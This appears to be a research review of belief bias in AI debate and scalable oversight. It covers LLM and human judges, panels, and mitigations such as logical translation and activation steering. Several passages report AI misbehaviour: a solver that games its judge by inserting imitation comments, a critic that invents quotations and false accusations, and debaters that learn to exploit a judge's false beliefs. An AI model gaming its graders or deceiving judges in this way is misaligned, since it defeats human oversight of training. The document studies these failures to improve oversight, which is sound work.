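The prompt may not have given Claude Sonnet 4 a belief. Without the prompt, the model answered 85.3% of the questions correctly before any debate. When told to hold the false general belief, it answered only 13.1% correctly. It presumably still knew most of the answers and gave wrong ones to comply with the prompt.

The judge's instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false answer may have found the reasons weak, or it may have prioritized the first instruction over the second. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect this conflict between instructions.

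GPT-5.2 provides the best evidence that the distinction between assigned beliefs and a model's own matters. When the prompt assigned no belief, its accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, so debate must have corrected more than a third of its initial mistakes. The same debates made it less accurate when the prompt assigned it a false belief. GPT-4o did the opposite, gaining seven points on average with assigned beliefs and losing 1.5 without them. How a model treats a belief it has been told to hold therefore seems a poor guide to how it treats its own.

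Changing a model's activations can induce a belief without giving the model an instruction to obey. Carro and colleagues tried this on three small open models, using directions they had extracted to represent each belief. Debate lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points when the induced belief was true, mostly because of Gemma 3 4B, and made little difference on average when it was false. So debate did not widen the gap between judges with true and false beliefs. But debate also lowered Gemma's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5% when no belief was induced, which suggests that Gemma couldn't follow the debates well enough to be a fair test.

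The difference between a belief and an instruction may also explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The personas in the COVID-19 study had views on the origin of the virus and on how well vaccines and masks work. Those views left most of the specific claims open, so a model could stay in character and still use what it knew. In the study of unfamiliar science, the assigned belief practically dictated the answer, so staying in character meant being wrong. For example, a judge assigned the belief that supersonic airliners never existed can't consistently agree that the United States banned them from carrying passengers.

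### What a ceiling near 90% hides

The cleaner test is of models with no induced belief, and on that test most of them gained little or nothing.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically reliable. The paper's title contrasts AI judges with people, but the people started at 41% and had far more room to improve.

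The effect of debate on a judge's accuracy depends partly on how accurate the judge was beforehand. Suppose a judge responded to debates as the human judges did, with 35% of its wrong answers corrected and 11% of its right ones overturned. Its accuracy would rise if it started below 77% and fall if it started above. A judge that started at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, would fall to 81.5%, a drop more than half as large as Claude's. The comparison is rough, because a judge that knows more should also be less likely to be persuaded out of a right answer. Even so, the changes in accuracy don't show that these models were worse than people at judging debates, and GPT-5.2 corrected its own mistakes at least as often as people corrected theirs.

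The ceiling also leaves very little evidence about the most important cases, where the judge starts out wrong. The experiment used 100 questions, each with the debaters in both orders, so a judge that starts at 90% accuracy has only about ten wrong answers for a debate to correct. Testing whether debate overcomes a model's real beliefs would require many questions that the model confidently gets wrong. These are hard to find for a strong model, especially on subjects where the experimenter can be sure of the answer.

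### When people already trust the AI

A person overseeing an AI system usually has a belief about the system as well as about the question. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and tested how well they caught its mistakes. The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

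In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This made little difference to overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others). It did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. People who had read both sides also moved less towards the model's answer.

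In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and better tools. Each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure which claims people checked. A wrong answer to a hard question can also contain many true statements, which an unbiased search would confirm.

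Trusting the model was reasonable, since someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than the average for either group in either study. The concern is that 20 minutes of checking added little. Ten people who did the research without an AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had one.

These studies tested trust in an assistant rather than prior views of the question, so they don't measure belief bias in the usual sense. But trust may cause the same problem in debates. A judge who knows or can guess which answer a generally reliable model would give could start out favoring the debater who defends it.

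### Rhetoric without a prior belief

Judges with no prior view can also weigh arguments badly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, but the evidence in the story stayed the same.

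On average, the rhetorical devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, compared with debates in which neither side used one. Moving a device from one side to the other would therefore change verdicts by about 17 points. In the unfamiliar-science study, people with true beliefs and people with false beliefs still differed by 26 points after the debate. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but rhetoric seems to have had an effect on the same scale as belief.

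The 8.6 points don't represent the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six language models and kept only debates in which the device made the argument more persuasive to at least one model and less persuasive to none. They also told the debaters which devices to use, so the study doesn't measure how often debaters would use them unprompted. None of the four devices had a statistically reliable effect on its own.

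People were also right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This apparent bias is even larger, but it may come from differences between the stories. There were only four, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because they considered it hard to manipulate through text alone. Their result still casts doubt on whether judges weigh objections fairly. If verdicts depend partly on length and jargon even among people with no reason to favour either suspect, then being open-minded is not enough to make a judge fair.

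### Objections that a judge can check

The best-known successes of debate come from tasks in which the judge had no belief to overcome. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time, and the debates also helped weaker models acting as judges. The judges started near chance because they had no way of knowing the answers, so the debaters only had to tell them what was in the story, which is easier than changing their minds.

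Another 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, removed that advantage on some tasks by letting the judge see everything the debaters could. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Carro and colleagues note that debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Their own results loosely fit that pattern. Debate lowered accuracy for the small open models, which were far weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too similar to it.

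More recent work finds that hidden information isn't essential if the judge can check the objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model (the critic) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison method, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

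Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. Unlike in those three, the critics in the two pairs with no improvement were no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judges stopped checking for themselves once a critic was involved. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The judges that benefited kept checking in both formats.

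Two of the three judges that benefited from debate tended to approve wrong solutions, and debate mainly led them to reject more of these. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject correct solutions, and its largest change was to accept more of them. The critic therefore reduced each judge's usual error, as a remedy for uneven scrutiny should.

This probably worked because the judge could check the critic's objections. If a critic gives an input on which a program produces the wrong output, the judge can trace the program and see whether the critic is right. It doesn't have to decide how much the objection matters, because a single failure shows that the program is wrong. But if a critic objects that a study of masks had too few participants, the judge can confirm that the study was small and still has to decide how far that weakens the conclusion. Its prior belief can influence that decision.

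### What a belief-following judge would teach

If developers use debate for training, biased verdicts also affect what the debaters learn. Suppose a judge's belief is right on 85% of questions, and after a debate the judge sides with that belief 93% of the time, roughly as Claude Sonnet 4 did with its induced beliefs. A debater that always argues for the true answer would win 80% of its debates, while one that always argues for the judge's belief would win 93%, with all of the extra reward coming from questions on which the judge is wrong.

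A debater can learn to exploit a judge's false beliefs without knowing what they are, because it tries different answers and training makes the winning ones more likely. This is easier when a single model judges every debate, since its false beliefs are the same each time. With a varied group of human judges, a falsehood that persuades one person may fail with the next.

Assigning sides at random stops a debater from choosing the popular answer, but it doesn't restore the lost incentive to argue well. In the usual statistical model of such choices, a small improvement in an argument raises the chance of winning in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance. This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.065 at 7% or 93%. A debater before the belief-following judge, whichever side it argues, therefore gains only about a quarter as much from a small improvement as it would if its chance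 of winning were 50%.

The most encouraging training experiment used mathematics problems, which the judge could work through itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash using verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task well, and RLAIF means training a model on an AI's judgments. In the simpler method, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate method, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution.

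Without a critic, the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and was doing so in almost every solution well before training ended. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. That accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters when developers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop.

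The critic eventually stopped conceding, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the reward favoured attack. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply in a third turn made that judge more reliable, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals added nothing when debate was used only to grade answers. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also improved the solver's accuracy while its critic learned to make spurious objections.

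None of these experiments measured whether the judge had a prior belief about the answer, but one result bears on what would happen if it did. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately using the correct answers. It learned to decide accurately whether solutions were right when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They attributed the slow improvement to a stubborn or inconsistent judge. The judge gave the critic little reward for arguing for the correct verdict, even though the critic was capable of recognising it.

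## What reduces the bias

Debate can't correct a judge that underweights good objections, so a remedy has to change what the judge reads, how it processes the text, what instructions it gets, or how many judges decide. The largest improvements so far have been on syllogisms, where a program can remove the subject matter without changing the right answer.

### Removing the content

A conclusion's subject matter can't bias a judge that has no access to it. Several SemEval entrants applied this idea by having a language model translate each argument and a program decide the verdict.

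Kartáč and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, translate each sentence of a syllogism into logical notation. It translated the sentences one at a time, so that its beliefs about the whole argument would be less likely to interfere. A theorem prover, a program that mechanically checks whether a conclusion follows, then gave the verdict. The prover was essential, because when the same model judged the translated formulas itself, its accuracy was 79.2%, lower than when it judged the original English. The formulas still contained English words as labels, so translation alone had not hidden the content.

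In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument with letters in place of its terms, in sentences such as "All B are A". A program then looked up whether the resulting form was valid.

Akinfaderin and Diallo relied less on their solver because faulty translations had made it reject about half of the valid arguments. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each argument, and the solver decided only when the vote was three to two, which happened with 76 of 960 arguments. The solver overturned the majority 30 times and was right in 19 of those cases.

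The table compares each system with the same kind of model judging without the program. The last column shows the content effect an unbiased system of the same accuracy would get by chance, calculated with the formula from Kartáč and colleagues.

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kartáč and colleagues (prover decides) | 84.2% → 95.8% | 14.7 → 2.3 | 3.7 → 2.0 |
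| Muhamad and colleagues (program looks up the form) | 98.4% → 100% | 2.1 → 0 | 2.0 → 0 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo (solver breaks ties) | 93.4% → 94.3% | 3.4 → 2.9 | 4.0 → 3.8 |

Only the first system started with a clear bias, and the prover removed nearly all of it. The other two started with no more bias than chance would produce, so their results provide little evidence about whether the method removes bias.

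Beliefs can also affect the translation. All 11 errors by Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver were rejections of valid arguments, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. If models translate unbelievable sentences less accurately, the bias enters before the solver runs. Translation can also go wrong in simpler ways. Muhamad and colleagues explain their method with an example in which "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice" becomes "All B are A", where B stands for felines and A for animals. That may be a slip in the paper rather than the system's real output.

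Unlike syllogisms, most arguments depend on what their terms mean. Suppose someone argues that masks prevent infection because a trial of 300 nurses found fewer infections among those who wore them. With letters replacing the words, the argument is that C prevents B because a trial of 300 As found less B among those who did C. Nobody could judge that argument without knowing how C might affect B and how else the As who did C might have differed from the rest. A translator could add the missing assumptions as premises, but a prior belief can influence which assumptions someone chooses and whether they judge them to be true. A program can still check the parts of an informal argument that have a definite answer, such as whether a percentage matches the figures it comes from.

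### Changing the activations

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to get the benefit of abstraction without translating the argument. They paired each syllogism with a version in letters, replacing "All flowers need water" with "All X need Y", and recorded a model's activations for both. They then trained small networks to predict the abstract activations from the ordinary ones. To judge a new syllogism, the model processes the text twice. The networks make their prediction from the first pass, and the method blends it into the activations of the model's middle layers during the second. The model's parameters don't change.

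The researchers scored six open models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between problems where belief and logic agree and problems where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a 25-point gap would score 60. The small networks raised the average score in English from 58.1 to 97.0. Fine-tuning the models on syllogisms did about as well (95.9), while step-by-step reasoning reached only 72.0. Although the small networks were trained only on English, they also raised the average score from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

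The networks probably learned more than how to ignore content. Their training pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument with the same correct verdict and pushed it away from one with the opposite verdict, which also teaches them to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Using the networks, all six models judged ordinary English syllogisms more accurately than abstract ones. If the method only removed the effect of content, the models should have done no better on the English syllogisms than on the abstract ones.

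The method also lowered scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, more on factual questions than on logical ones. A developer can switch the method off for factual questions, but a judge in a debate needs its knowledge and its logic at the same time. Training the networks requires an abstract version of each argument, which informal arguments don't have. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial models lack.

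### Changing the instruction

Telling a judge to set its beliefs aside has had little success. None of the prompts that Zahraei and colleagues tried closed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. Giving a judge a specific procedure may work better than telling it what to ignore.

*Failing to Falsify* tested two such procedures on a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. On each of 45 turns, the model guesses the rule and then tests three more numbers. The researchers compared how often the model proposed numbers that its guess ruled out and numbers that its guess allowed. They tested eleven set-ups, including three models both with and without extended reasoning. With the ordinary prompt, all eleven mostly proposed numbers that fitted their guess. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning tried to disprove its guess about once for every seven times it tried to confirm it.

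Both procedures come from research on people. In "Think in opposites", the model is instructed to pick a property of its last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. After 2-4-6, which rises, it might try 6-4-2. In "Dual goal", the model has to find two rules at once, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so neither answer means that a test failed.

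| | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

(These are average rates of finding the rule, calculated from the published results for each model.)

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to the six set-ups with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning did not itself make models test their guesses harder. Qwen3-32B tried to disprove its guesses much less often with extended reasoning than without it, yet it found more rules (41% against 33%).

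The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed while following the "opposites" prompt, to teach them to propose such tests without the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model almost tripled its success rate when trained on the 32-billion-parameter model's tests. Models trained on their own "opposites" tests also improved at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, though less than when given the prompt for that task.

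The training also seemed to help with mathematics. Models attempted competition problems and had up to five more tries after being told an answer was wrong. The share of problems the smaller model solved rose from 33% to 60% on one set and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains, of seven and two points, were not statistically reliable.

A judge assesses arguments rather than proposing tests, so the equivalent might be an instruction to list the best objections to whichever side it favours. That could make it look for faults more evenly on both sides, but it wouldn't help a judge that finds the faults and excuses them. The instruction could also go too far, because a judge that attacked every conclusion it believed would reject some good arguments. In the number task, "opposites" works well partly because most of the hidden rules are broad. When the true rule is narrower than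 the guess, testing the guess with numbers that fit it is a good strategy.

### Hiding names and opinions

Some biases depend on who is involved rather than on what the argument claims, and a developer can try to reduce these by masking names. In *Poli-Bias*, masking the countries' names barely changed the judge's scores. On a scale of 0 to 15, it lowered the scores for countries in conflict or political tension by only 0.20 points more than the scores for invented countries. That judge had little bias of this kind to remove, so the result doesn't show how well masking would work on a judge with more.

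The scenarios in *Poli-Bias* were also easy to mask because they took place in the future and used place names such as "Eastville". A real article about a war would contain many other clues to the countries involved.

Hiding information should work best against sycophancy, because a judge can't defer to an opinion that isn't in its prompt. A developer can easily leave out the user's views, profile and earlier messages. But hiding information can't prevent belief bias about the claim itself. If the claim is about bleach and COVID-19, hiding those words would leave the judge with nothing to assess.

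### Why judges with the same belief don't correct one another

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels biases that run in opposite directions. In *CoEval* (2026), one judge on a panel of four tended to score longer answers lower and another tended to score them higher, and the panel's average showed no detectable preference for length. Belief bias is less likely to cancel, because models learn from much the same text and may pick up the same misconceptions.

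Suppose several judges share a belief that is true on 80% of questions. After a debate, each judge is right 90% of the time when the belief is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Apart from the shared belief, their mistakes are unrelated, and the majority decides.

| Judges | Right when the belief is true | Right when the belief is false | Right overall | Right overall if all mistakes were unrelated |
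|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 22% | 82% | 88% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 13% | 82% | 95% |

Voting removes the judges' individual mistakes but strengthens the one they share. Going from one judge to seven raises overall accuracy by four points but lowers accuracy on the questions where the belief is false from 30% to 13%. With a very large panel, the majority would follow the belief and be right 80% of the time.

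A standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges, *k*, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In the example φ is 0.34, so the seven judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

Real panels look similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with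 the same individual error rates reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but they disagreed on many of the items. If the models shared a defensible reading that most of those people rejected, Kohli would have counted it as a shared mistake.

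Choosing judges from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Of the combinations it tested, a mix of leading commercial models and open ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

### Voting and deliberation after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges in their study of unfamiliar science. They gave each judge, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, either the true or the false general belief, so that a narrow majority of each panel (two of three, or four of seven) held the same one. The judges read the debate separately and then voted.

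The panels mostly followed their majority's belief. After the debate, three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time when most members held the true belief and 12.1% when most held the false one. Across both kinds of panel, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, but not reliably. Seven judges did not do reliably better than three. Weighting the votes by the judges' stated confidence brought the seven-judge panels to 62.1% after the debate, compared with 63.1% before it.

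Voting added only one to four points to people's accuracy after a debate, though it appeared to help much more. The researchers sorted 216 people into groups of three after they had judged debates alone. The accuracy of the groups' majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of this gain came from the debate, since individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after it. Before the debate, when individuals were right slightly less than half the time, voting lowered accuracy. Groups in which most people held the false general belief were still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

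Weighting judges' answers by confidence helps only if confident judges are more often right. People who rated their confidence at 75 or higher after a debate were right 74% of the time. But models assigned a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Weighting by confidence would therefore not correct the errors of a panel whose members all believed the same falsehood.

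In other panels, the judges discussed the debate for three rounds before giving a final verdict. Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve accuracy, which went from 50.5% to 50.0% with three judges and from 50.9% to 48.1% with seven. It mainly led judges to conform. In the three-judge panels, minority judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority judges. Minority judges who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, though the difference was not reliable with three judges.

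When the panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers scored a failure to agree as a wrong answer. This happened in 4.1% of panels, so the scoring rule could account for most of the drop.

Mixed panels did better. Carro and colleagues drew seven judges at random from five models and gave each a demographic persona as well as a belief. Discussion raised these judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it had been 61.3% before they read the debate, so the whole procedure gained only three percentage points. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the personas. The mixed panels also contained the judges that were least faithful to an assigned false belief. Discussion may have helped by bringing out correct information the models already had, which wouldn't happen with a false belief that all of them really held.

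Discussion did not make people more accurate either. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Other work on panels also suggests that judges shouldn't talk to each other before they decide. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model compare two answers while a second model criticised its verdict. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers. For one judge, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the verdict stayed the same 77% of the time without a critic but only 59% of the time after one exchange with DeepSeek-V3, and further exchanges recovered little of the lost consistency. The judge also became less consistent when one answer was longer or when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred it.

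A different design resisted these biases better. In it, another model read several independent verdicts, and the resistance was greater if that model wrote its own verdict instead of picking one. But the measure counts every change of verdict, so a critic that merely made the judge more erratic would seem to make it more biased. Ma and colleagues also didn't test belief bias, and a model that shares the panel's belief would have little reason to overrule the panel.

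### Checks on a judge

Anyone who relies on a model judge can test it without access to its activations or training data. The most useful check is to ask the judge for its own answer before showing it any argument. Carro and colleagues displayed both statements and asked the judge which was correct and how confident it was. But in their single-judge debates, the final prompt included the judge's earlier answer and an instruction to take it into account, which may have made the judge less likely to change its answer. It is safer to ask in a separate conversation and keep the answer out of the debate.

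On questions with known answers, a user can count how often the judge changed a wrong answer to the right one. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 15 of the debates, and 13 of those changes were corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer in 22, and only five were corrections. A user who knew this would have good reason to trust an answer that GPT-5.2 changed after a debate, and to distrust one that Claude Sonnet 4 changed.

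Another check, used by Zahraei and colleagues, is to negate the claim. The user asks the judge to score a bare claim and its opposite, then equally good arguments for each. If the judge is assessing only the quality of the argument, the scores for the two sides should match. If it is assessing truth, the scores may differ, but the gap should change when one side has a strong argument and the other a weak one. Negation also exposes a judge that agrees with whatever it reads, because it will accept both the claim and its opposite.

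The user should also run the judge twice, swapping the order of the arguments. Order had a very large effect on the small open models that Carro and colleagues tested. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%, so order explains much of its poor performance after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable difference when tested with assigned beliefs. If the verdict changes with the order, the user should treat it as undecided. But a judge that always picks the side it already believes will give the same verdict in both orders, so this check does not detect belief bias.
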